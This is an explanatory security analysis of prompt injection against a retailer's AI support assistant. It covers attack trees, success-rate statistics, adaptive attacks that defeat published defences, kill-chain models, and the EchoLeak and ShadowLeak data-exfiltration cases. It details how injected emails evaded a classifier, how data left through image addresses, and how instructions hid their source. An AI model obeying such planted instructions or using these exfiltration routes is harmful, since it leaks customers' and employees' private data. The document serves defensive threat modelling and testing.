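Attackers may also use two flaws with equal scores at very different rates. The Ivanti and EmailGPT flaws can both have the maximum exploitability score. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-22457* lists the Ivanti flaw as exploited since April 2025, including in ransomware campaigns, while the official EmailGPT record showed no exploitation in June 2024. FIRST designed the base metrics to describe qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every user's environment, so they leave out how often attackers target one retailer.

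### Probabilities and their assumptions

If the team knows how likely each step is to succeed, it can calculate the attack's chance of success instead of taking the minimum. The chance that two steps both succeed is the chance that the first succeeds multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds once the first has. If several routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing.

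The minimum rule can overstate the likelihood of a long attack. Four independent steps with a 50% chance each succeed together about 6% of the time, but the rule rates the attack at 50%. The maximum rule can understate the risk to a system with many weak points. Three independent routes with a 20% chance each give the attacker a 49% chance overall, but the rule leaves it at 20%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. The two errors can partly cancel out in a large tree, but you can't tell from the final grade whether they have.

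Attack sets that share leaves aren't independent, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were. Suppose the retailer estimates a 30% chance that a malicious forum post reaches a victim's session within a year, and a 40% chance that the model then obeys it at least once. The chance of both is 12%. If email and images are both open, and the attacker can get the records out by either route whenever the model obeys, the chance is still 12%, because {a2, B, d1} and {a2, B, d2} both need the same post to get through and the same model to obey. Treating the two sets as independent 12% chances would wrongly give 23%.

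A probability, unlike a grade, can show whether a control is worth its price. If a leak would cost the retailer $200,000, a 12% chance of one each year means an expected annual loss of $24,000, so closing both ways out for $3,000 a year would be well worth it. But if the real chance were 1.2%, the expected loss would be $2,400 and the same controls would cost more than they saved.

The team can often avoid guessing an exact probability by calculating the break-even point. If the controls cost $3,000 a year and prevent a $200,000 loss, they are worth buying when the yearly chance of that loss is above $3,000 / $200,000, or 1.5%. The team then only has to decide whether the chance is clearly higher than that. If people disagree about whether it is 5% or 20%, they can close both ways out without settling the disagreement, since either figure is well above 1.5%.

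For many ordinary software flaws, EPSS, another scoring system from FIRST, predicts the chance that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. GCVE's *CVE-2025-22457* gives about 10% for the Ivanti flaw. That forecast covers the internet as a whole, so a company with an exposed, unpatched gateway shouldn't conclude that it has a 90% chance of being safe. The retailer has no comparable estimate of how often its own fine-tuned model will follow instructions in a forum post, so it has to measure that itself.

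### What the retailer can rely on

Neither Van hamme and colleagues nor Nagaraja and Bahsi compare their scores with the outcomes of real or simulated attacks. Their case studies show that people can do the calculations and that the results change sensibly when controls close a route. They do not show whether a path scoring 9 succeeds more often than one scoring 6, or how many attacks, if any, a drop from 3.89 to 2.22 prevents. Van hamme and colleagues keep their scales coarse, write down each rating so that others can challenge it, and suggest using test results and operational logs to improve the ratings.

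The retailer should probably begin with ordered ratings, because it already knows the permissions and roughly who might attack it. CVSS is a better fit for the ordinary flaws that affect R and X, such as a weakness in the registry's login page, and the retailer's security staff may already use it to score them. CVSS would be a poor basis for ranking B against P.

The team can test the ranking by raising and lowering each uncertain leaf by one grade. If B rises to High, {a1, B, C} and {a2, B, d1} both score 9, the same as the insider's attack. If B falls to Low, both drop to 3. The priority of these two attacks therefore depends on the rating for B, which is a guess about the model, whereas the ratings for C and d1 come from reading the code. Restricting the lookup tool and the email addresses makes sense at any of these ratings. For decisions that depend on B, such as whether to pay for a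 better filter, the team needs a measured success rate.

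## Estimating the behaviour of a non-deterministic model

To measure leaf B, "the model obeys", the team has to test a non-deterministic model, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Even a precise estimate of how often the model follows a planted instruction covers only the texts the team tried, and an attacker can write others.

### Why the same input can lead to different actions

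Most of the variation comes from sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the context contains a malicious forum post, and the model gives a 97% probability to a token that begins an ordinary answer and 3% to one that begins a request to email out the customer's record. About 3 in 100 customers who ask the question would have their records emailed out.

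A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities before rescaling, and the chance of the email falls from 3% to about 0.1%. A low temperature makes the assistant more predictable but not necessarily safer. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so this attack would never work, but one with a 51% chance would work every time.

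Small numerical differences can change the output even at a temperature of zero. Computers store most fractions with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits of the sum. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A server often processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which its chips add numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A test result can depend on how busy the server was.

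Tests that use the same customer question often still give the model different input, because the rest of the context can change. For instance, a forum post added overnight can push a malicious post out of the search results. The team can account for this by saving the whole context of each test.

The model may also have changed. A company that offers a model over the internet can update the model or the filters around it without changing the model's name. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed, although the filters may still change. The retailer runs its own copy, so no outsider can update it unannounced, but each quarterly fine-tuning makes earlier test results out of date.

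### The attacker chooses the input

The team can estimate the success rate of one attack text as precisely as it likes by running the text many times. The team is much less certain which text an attacker will find. Attackers look for texts that work unusually well, so the average success rate of the team's own texts is a poor estimate of how well the attacker's eventual text will work.

Suppose every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Suppose instead that 1% of texts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. Trying 100 different texts raises the chance to about 63%, and once the attacker finds a working text, it works on every customer whose session retrieves it.

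A test with many different texts would give an average success rate of about 1% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the team has to run each text several times and see whether the successes are spread across the texts or come from a few of them.

### Published rates by number of attempts

Some developers publish success rates for prompt injection attacks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a test built with Gray Swan and government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers chose because they worked on many models. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent.

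| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | About 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | About 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | About 38% |

The reported rates rise more slowly than independence would predict, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol. You'd expect this if some scenarios are easy to attack and others are hard. The comparison between companies is only approximate because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards.

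An older model shows the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 against attackers who refine their texts. These are the results with extended reasoning switched on:

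| Setting | Test size | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18%, in 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25%, in 1 scenario |
| Browser use | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 11 | No successes |

The coding attacker had practised on earlier models, while the computer-use attacker practised directly on the test cases. In the browser test, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic thinks these conditions favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

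In the computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. The average therefore describes none of the scenarios well. A company whose assistant resembled the vulnerable scenario would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

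The setting can affect an attack's success rate as much as the model does. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so they may be less precise than the decimals suggest.

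Developers also report different quantities. A later VentureBeat article compares OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's attack success rate of 31.5% for a browser agent. OpenAI's score measures resistance to known attacks on one type of system, while Anthropic's rate measures how often attackers who adapt succeed. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1 would give 3.7% and make lower better for both, but the results still wouldn't be comparable.

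Independent tests help estimate a model's behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same tests on models from many companies and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The 15 attacks were all different, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

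The low rate for Gemini 4 Argon is for 15 attempts. With up to 320 attempts per scenario, the attackers in Kurakin and colleagues' test beat the same model in about a third of scenarios. The two tests differ in other ways, including the attackers' goals, but a rate for 15 attempts is a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do.

### What a test without successes can rule out

Suppose the team runs 300 independent trials and the model never obeys. The true rate of obeying could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. A higher rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

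If no trial succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 trials without a success. If some trials succeed, the team should report an interval. With 3 successes in 300 trials, the estimate is 1% and the 95% interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%.

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time can still do a lot of harm. If 500 customers a year ask a question that retrieves the same malicious post, and the model follows its instructions 1% of the time, the retailer should expect five leaks a year and has a 99% chance of at least one.

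Intervals also help a team avoid overinterpreting small changes. Zhu and colleagues saw the rate of successful attacks rise by about one percentage point with one prompt-based defence, but with 576 cases the interval around the original rate extends about three points in either direction. The result is good evidence that the defence didn't help much, but weak evidence that it made attacks more likely to succeed.

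All these calculations assume independent trials. If ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios produced no successes, the 1,290 attempts would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.2%. But if attempts within a scenario nearly always succeed or fail together, the test has only about 129 independent trials and the bound is 2.3%. This applies to the result reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is very good, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the problem is solved.

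Neither bound covers a kind of attack that the test left out. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of a safety feature in Anthropic's coding agent. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found no successful attacks. A researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

Large collections of attacks can also contain less variety than their size suggests. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which two automated attack tools produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the same small model. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it with new attacks on 40 tasks already known to be vulnerable. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in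 19 tasks and the model trained on the smaller collection in 11.

The researchers attribute this to the tools rewording the same few tricks. Both tools checked for variety by measuring differences in wording, and one could pass its check by changing capital letters. With only 40 tasks, the gap between 19 and 11 could be partly due to chance, although the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other setups. A team should therefore count the techniques it has tried as well as the texts.

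### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

A static test uses attack texts written before the defence existed, while an adaptive attack takes the defence into account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

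The attacks all repeat the same basic loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, scores the system's responses and revises the most promising ones. In some experiments, a language model rewrote texts that had partly worked, or the researchers trained a model to write better attacks. In one case, they used the target model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

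| Type of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
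| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks part of the context with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. The rate originally reported for MetaSecAlign was 2%. The rates for all three defences rose above 95% when only the attacker changed.

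An attack can be more likely to succeed when the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool call again, the outside text probably caused it. The automated search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with it.

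On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated tool's failure to break a system is therefore weak evidence that a person would fail too.

These percentages don't predict what will happen to a particular company, because the researchers deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power. The search against detectors also used their confidence scores, which a scammer on the retailer's forum wouldn't see. The tests differed from one defence to another, so we can't conclude from PIGuard's 71% that it is the best of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are a good reason to disregard a low success rate from a static test when the attacker can adapt.

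### When two filters miss the same attacks

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%. The combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much their failures overlap.

Two filters trained on similar examples are likely to share blind spots. Both may miss an injection phrased as an ordinary office procedure, for example. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still got through when they combined several detectors. The average pass rate also matters less when an attacker searches for a text that gets past both filters, because even if only 1% of texts pass, the attacker needs only one of them.

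One layer of Anthropic's browser safeguards inspects incoming data and another inspects the actions the model requests. Anthropic describes the layers as failing independently. Checking at different points is a good reason to expect their failures to overlap less, but it doesn't make those failures statistically independent, since a harmful action that looks like a normal part of the task could get past both layers.

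Anthropic's computer-use results also show that an added layer may do little in some scenarios. When Claude Opus 5 ran without extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 0.39% of the time without the checks on incoming data and 0.43% with them. The difference is one success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic rightly treats as noise. But if the checks had caught most of the attacks that fooled the model, the success rate would have fallen noticeably, as it did in the coding test.

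The retailer's team can measure how much the two filters' misses overlap by sending the same attacks through both and counting how many pass both. If 100 out of 1,000 attacks get past one filter and the other stops only 40 of those, the combined miss rate is 6%. It would be 1% if each filter missed 10% of attacks independently of the other.

### Measuring leaf B

A measurement is useful to the retailer only if somebody can repeat it and see what it covers. The team could proceed like this:

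1. Fix the configuration. The team records the model version, any adapter, the system prompt, tool descriptions, temperature, filters and serving software, and tests against a saved copy of the retrieval store.
2. Define success as an action. A program checks whether the model requested an email to a test address or wrote an invented record into an image address. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges can make mistakes and that attackers can learn to fool them.
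3. Test each route separately. Customers' messages and forum posts get their own rates, and so do the email tool and the chat page's images.
4. Use several techniques, write several texts for each and run every text many times.
5. Give skilled testers the details of the defences and let them revise their attacks. The team records how many attempts they made and how much time they had.
6. Report the successes, attempts and intervals, both for all runs together and by text. The team also checks that the assistant still answers ordinary questions. In a test described by Help Net Security, an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only about 16% of users' tasks while under attack.

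Adaptive testers are especially important for a strong model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces a model trained to find such attacks, reports that the company's latest models already score so well on the common robustness tests that the tests reveal little more. A small retailer can't build its own attack-finding model, but it can pay a tester for a few days.

Suppose the team writes 60 texts for each route and runs each text 20 times. These results are invented:

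| Route | Successful runs | Texts that worked at least once | Best text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | 30 of 1,200 (2.5%) | 24 of 60 | 2 of 20 runs |
| Forum post | 30 of 1,200 (2.5%) | 2 of 60 | 20 of 20 runs |

The averages are identical, but the routes behave differently. The results for customers' messages are about what you'd expect if every run had an independent 2.5% chance of success. A dishonest customer could send almost any of the texts 100 times and have a 92% chance of at least one success. The retailer can make this harder by detecting repeated attempts and blocking the account.

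On the forum, most texts never worked, but one worked in all 20 runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 86%. A scammer who found that text would need only one post, and blocking accounts that make repeated attempts in the chat wouldn't help. The team would have missed this more urgent problem if it had reported only "2.5% for both routes".

The team can fix the fault that this text exposed, but removing one text from the results doesn't lower the rate for texts nobody has tried. It should write new texts using the same technique and test again. If the team picks the best of 60 texts, it shouldn't quote that text's rate from the same runs, because luck may have raised it. Another 50 runs of that text would give a fairer estimate.

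### When to assume that the injection succeeds

For some decisions, the team needs to measure how often a model obeys an attacker. A test found rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so a team that assumed every model always obeys would wrongly treat the two as equally good choices. Measured rates also let the team check whether a new version is worse than the last one and whether an expensive filter makes any difference. Lowering the rate helps even if it never reaches zero, because attackers have to make more attempts and the retailer has more chances to notice.

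Rates are most trustworthy when nobody is searching for the worst input. An accident such as the mistaken database change in MATRA happens during ordinary work, so the team can estimate its frequency from a sample of ordinary requests. The estimate will go out of date as requests change.

The argument for assuming compromise is that an attacker can keep searching after the team has stopped testing. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a defence inside the model can reduce the number of incidents but can't guarantee a limit. They quote OpenAI's view, close to David C's, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Van hamme and colleagues similarly leave the rating for manipulating the agent at High.

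This is a design assumption, and a real attack may still fail. With it, the team doesn't have to defend a precise number that it can't really know. For the retailer, setting B to "succeeds" leaves only a1 and C to assess in {a1, B, C}. Any customer can type a message, so whether a dishonest customer can get other people's records depends only on C. For {a2, B, d1}, the team has to consider whether a malicious post can reach a customer's session and whether the email tool can send the data to a stranger, even if the test results for B are excellent.

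Making this assumption everywhere would be too restrictive. A manipulated model can always give bad advice about a router, so the retailer would have to remove forum posts from the retrieval store and perhaps take the assistant off its website. If bad advice usually wastes ten minutes of a customer's time, a low measured rate and a quick way to report mistakes may be enough.

The retailer should therefore set B to "succeeds" in the tree for customer records, where a single success could permanently expose someone's address. It should do the same if it lets the assistant pay refunds without a limit. For minor and reversible harms, it can use the upper end of each route's measured interval. It can also use measured rates to choose between models and filters, but a low rate doesn't justify leaving the lookup tool unrestricted.

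## Arranging attacks as a kill chain

If the retailer's team assumes that the model will follow a planted instruction, it has to stop the attack before the model reads the text or after the model answers. The team can write each minimal attack set as a timeline to find out how long each step takes and what traces it leaves.

### A timeline for one attack set

The set {a2, B, d2} is a good one to start with. A scammer plants instructions in a forum post, the model follows them in a victim's session, and the chat page leaks the victim's records by loading an image from the scammer's server. The team works backward from the leak, asking at each step what must have happened just before. They place leaf d2, a standing permission, beside the step that uses it. The times below are invented.

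| When | Event | What the attacker needs | Evidence | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The week before | The scammer asks the assistant about routers to see which answers draw on the forum | A customer account | Many similar questions from one account | Days |
| Monday, 15:00 | The scammer publishes the post | A forum account and wording that matches a common question | The post, its author and its time | 11 hours |
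| Tuesday, 02:00 | The nightly program copies the post into the retrieval store | Nobody has removed the post | A log of new passages | About 17 hours |
| Tuesday, 19:30 | A customer's question retrieves the post, and the model puts the customer's records into an image address | The model obeys (B) | The retrieved passages and the saved answer | Seconds at most |
| Immediately afterwards | The browser loads the image | The page accepts any image address (d2) | The saved answer | None, because the records have left |
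| Later | The same thing happens to other customers | The post is still in the store | The same unknown address in several answers | Until somebody removes the post |

The 17 hours come from the earlier assumption that 500 customers a year ask a matching question. Staff have more than a day to find the post before it is likely to do harm, but once a customer asks that question, only software is fast enough to prevent the harm.

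Removing the post later still limits the damage. It would reach about 41 sessions in 30 days but only about 4 in three days.

The team should also check who holds each piece of evidence. The browser sends the image request straight to the scammer's server, so the retailer's own network logs won't contain it. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, hidden text in an email made the agent visit an attacker's web address containing data from the inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this request came from the provider's side, so it could be missing from both the user's browser and the employer's monitoring.

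### Two chains with different stages

Two newer chains fit the retailer's attack better than the original one because the scammer installs no software. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from September 2025, has five stages (recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact) and a loop for agents that plan their own actions. Schneier and colleagues describe a seven-stage chain for promptware. This is their term for malicious input that exploits an application's permissions through its model. An earlier version of their paper had five stages, without separate stages for reconnaissance or command and control.

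| What happens | NVIDIA's stage | Promptware stage |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the system from outside | Recon | None |
| The attacker puts text where the system will read it | Poison | Part of initial access |
| The text enters the context | Hijack | Initial access |
| The model does something it would normally refuse | Hijack | Privilege escalation |
| The injected text makes the model reveal its tools and data | None | Reconnaissance |
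| The text remains available for later use | Persist | Persistence |
| The model fetches new orders from the attacker | Iterate/pivot loop | Command and control |
| The attack spreads to other users or systems | Iterate/pivot loop | Lateral movement |
| The attack does its harm | Impact | Actions on objective |

NVIDIA's "poison" stage covers more than poisoning does in the attack tree, because it includes messages that attackers type into their own chats.

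Reconnaissance comes at different points in the two chains because NVIDIA's follows the attacker's whole effort, while the one by Schneier and colleagues follows the injected text. The attacker's effort begins with a person looking for ways to get text into the system and for tools worth misusing. In the other chain, reconnaissance can't happen until a model reads the injected text. Somebody who plants instructions on a web page may not know which assistant will read them, so they can instruct the model to examine its files and tools before choosing what to do next. An attacker who wrote the text for one known application can skip this step.

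Both kinds of reconnaissance can occur in the same attack, but they leave different traces. The scammer's test questions appear in the retailer's chat log days before any harm. A planted instruction to list the assistant's tools would run in a victim's session, perhaps seconds before the leak.

Neither chain is a reliable timeline. In an NVIDIA example very close to the retailer's, a post on a developer forum enters a retrieval store and later makes the model leak internal documents through the user's browser. "Persist" comes after "hijack" in NVIDIA's chain, but the post was already in the store before the model first read it. A team that followed the chain's order would put the nightly copying after the customer's question. Writing the timeline first and then adding the stage names as labels is better.

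The chains also cover different attack sets. NVIDIA's poison stage includes training data, so it covers {P, d2}, where poisoned tickets give the model a backdoor. The promptware chain starts when text enters the context, so it has no obvious place for a model that is already compromised. Neither chain suits {X}, where a malicious file runs code on the server, but the original seven stages describe that attack well. NVIDIA's chain is probably enough for the current assistant. If the retailer adds memory or a second agent, the promptware chain's separate stages for remote orders and spread would be useful.

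### Counting the stages in 36 cases

Schneier and colleagues assign kill chain stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In one of the longest chains, researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. The instructions used a delayed tool request to get the assistant to act, remained in the user's workspace with the invitation, and made Google Assistant open Zoom. The attack then secretly streamed video of the user, who had only asked about upcoming meetings. Schneier and colleagues count five stages, because the researchers demonstrated neither reconnaissance nor command and control.

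The paper gives inconsistent totals. Its abstract counts at least 21 cases with four or more stages, and its introduction at least 15. The main table contains 22, of which 13 have four stages and 9 have five. The 15 matches the cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone. No case has more than five stages. Counting the table's entries by stage gives these totals:

| Stage | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
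| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

Some of these entries are debatable. In this chain, privilege escalation means jailbreaking, but the entry for EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, only describes the automatic mixing of retrieved material. If privilege escalation were removed from EchoLeak and two similar cases, the number of cases with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 19.

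The choice of cases matters more, because the abstract describes them as "prominent" and elaborate attacks probably attract more attention than simple ones. The collection is good evidence that attacks with four or five stages can work against products in real use. It can't show that 61% of all attacks on language models have that many stages, or how often criminals attempt them, since many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations.

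The growth is also weaker than it looks. The number of cases with four or more stages rose from none in 2023 to 7 in 2024 and 15 in the last period, but the total number of cases also rose, from 3 to 12 to 21. The average length was 2.7 stages in 2023, 3.75 in 2024 and 3.95 afterwards, so most of the increase depends on three early cases. Only 8 of the 21 latest cases include lateral movement, although Schneier and colleagues call persistence and lateral movement standard components.

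### EchoLeak from email to leak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs turned this into a leak:

1. Preparation: they wanted Copilot to retrieve their email in response to many different questions. Studying what one employee might ask would have produced few matches, so they wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary office topics.
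2. Delivery: Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier missed it.
3. Retrieval: an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot added the email to a context that also contained internal material.
4. Obedience: the model followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in the context and wrote it into a web address.
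5. Exit: Microsoft's filter removed ordinary outside links but missed another way of writing them. The researchers used an image so that the browser would contact the address without a click. The page allowed images only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from any address, so the data reached the researchers' server.
6. Concealment: the email asked its reader not to refer to it, so Copilot didn't name it as a source.

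In NVIDIA's terms, preparation is recon, delivery is poison, retrieval and obedience are hijack, and exit is impact. The email also persists in the mailbox. The promptware paper's chain has four stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and actions on objective. Neither chain has a stage for concealment, although concealment can give an attack more time. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image.

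The email could stay in the mailbox until somebody asked a suitable question. The attack could then finish within a single answer, too quickly for anyone to intervene. The safeguards did make the researchers' work harder. Their first version worked only if the victim clicked a link, and another only if the victim accepted an invitation to a SharePoint site. If Microsoft had closed the Teams route, the remaining versions would have required an action that a cautious employee might not take.

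Ravia believes that customers could not have prevented the attack by changing administrator settings or user behaviour. A timeline should therefore record which organisation can act at each step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the fix in May, before publication on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected.

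Severity scores don't help a company find the step where it could intervene. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, while NVD scored it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from a production system. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The promptware table supports him on the basic method, since it includes similar leaks from Slack AI and from Copilot itself in 2024. Ravia claims more narrowly that EchoLeak was the first to need no particular user action and to have no restriction on which data it could take. Reddy and Gujral worked from public reports and didn't reproduce the attack, so their case study adds no independent evidence that it worked.

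### Measuring where attempts fail

Successful attacks can't show where most attempts stop. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, looked at this using 461,640 submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge. Participants wrote emails intended to make an assistant send particular content to a particular address. The outcomes were:

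| Outcome | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| The assistant didn't retrieve the email | About 1.8% |
| The assistant retrieved it, but a defence detected it | 49.66% |
| It got past the defence, but the assistant didn't use the email tool | 46.80% |
| The assistant used the tool with the wrong content | 0.71% |
| The assistant used the tool with the wrong address | 0.27% |
| The attack succeeded completely | 0.72% |

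The defences stopped about half of the submissions, and nearly all of the rest failed because the assistant didn't use the tool. Of the attacks that got past the defences and triggered the tool, about 42% succeeded completely. A single success rate of 0.72% doesn't show either fact. The complete success rate was 0.814% in the challenge's first phase and 0.337% in its second.

The stages don't always follow one another in strict order. Hashmi and colleagues also report that the assistant used the tool in 11.11% of first-phase submissions and 6.31% of second-phase ones, far above the 1.7% in the last three rows of the table, probably because it often used the tool for emails that the defence had detected. Dividing one stage's published rate by the previous stage's would therefore give a misleading estimate of an attack's chance of advancing. A team measuring its own system should record the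 result of every stage for each attempt.

Hashmi and colleagues then trained programs to predict which emails would advance. They scored the programs by F1, which is 1 if a program finds every case without false alarms. When they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, F1 was 0.053 for predicting that the assistant would use the tool and 0.939 for predicting the correct address once it had used the tool. They conclude that later stages are easier to learn.

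This conclusion is doubtful. If nearly nine in ten tool uses had the correct address, a program that always predicted "correct" would score about as well. The AUC was 0.625 for the address and 0.704 for the use of the tool (0.5 is no better than guessing), which suggests the opposite. The advice to check the tool's arguments is still sound, because ordinary code can compare a recipient with the permitted address without predicting anything.

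The stage-based detector is not yet a dependable defence. Under its strict setting, its average F1 across five collections was 0.406, compared with 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors. But it caught only 2.33% of the attacks in an NVIDIA collection, while GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model, caught about 75% with a similar false-alarm rate on a set of harmless texts. The challenge involved one assistant with particular defences, so the retailer can reuse the measurement method but not the percentages.

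### When an attack skips stages

Schneier and colleagues call reconnaissance and command and control optional. Persistence is necessary only for command and control, so an attack can skip both. At the retailer, {a1, B, C} needs no persistence because the attacker can type the message again, and {E, F} can extract memorised records without planting any text.

Hutchins and colleagues' argument that blocking one stage ends an attempt therefore holds only for stages the attempt must pass through. Preventing remote orders would not have stopped EchoLeak. For each attack set, the team should mark every stage as necessary, optional or absent, and look for break points among the necessary ones.

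The absent stages are still useful when the design changes. If the retailer plans to add memory, for example, the team can go back to {a2, B, d2} and add a planted memory entry to the timeline, along with the evidence it would leave and the time the team would have to respond.

### When an attack finishes in one turn

An agent can carry out several steps before any person sees the result. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* argues that an attacker can combine reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery in a single piece of content, which takes effect as soon as the model reads it. Its example is a coding agent that opens a bug report containing an injection. The agent reads a file of passwords without approval, encodes them and sends them to an attacker's domain. A plan that relies on an analyst noticing one stage and blocking the next does not work against such an attack.

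The order of the steps still matters for software. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, explains that operations can each be legitimate but harmful in combination. A coding agent has good reasons to read files and fetch web pages, but it could use both to send the contents of a password file to an unknown domain. The surrounding program receives every tool request before the tool runs, so it can compare the request with what came earlier in the same turn. It can't always see what a remote service does afterwards. At the retailer, the program could stop an email to an unfamiliar address if the assistant had just looked up a customer's record.

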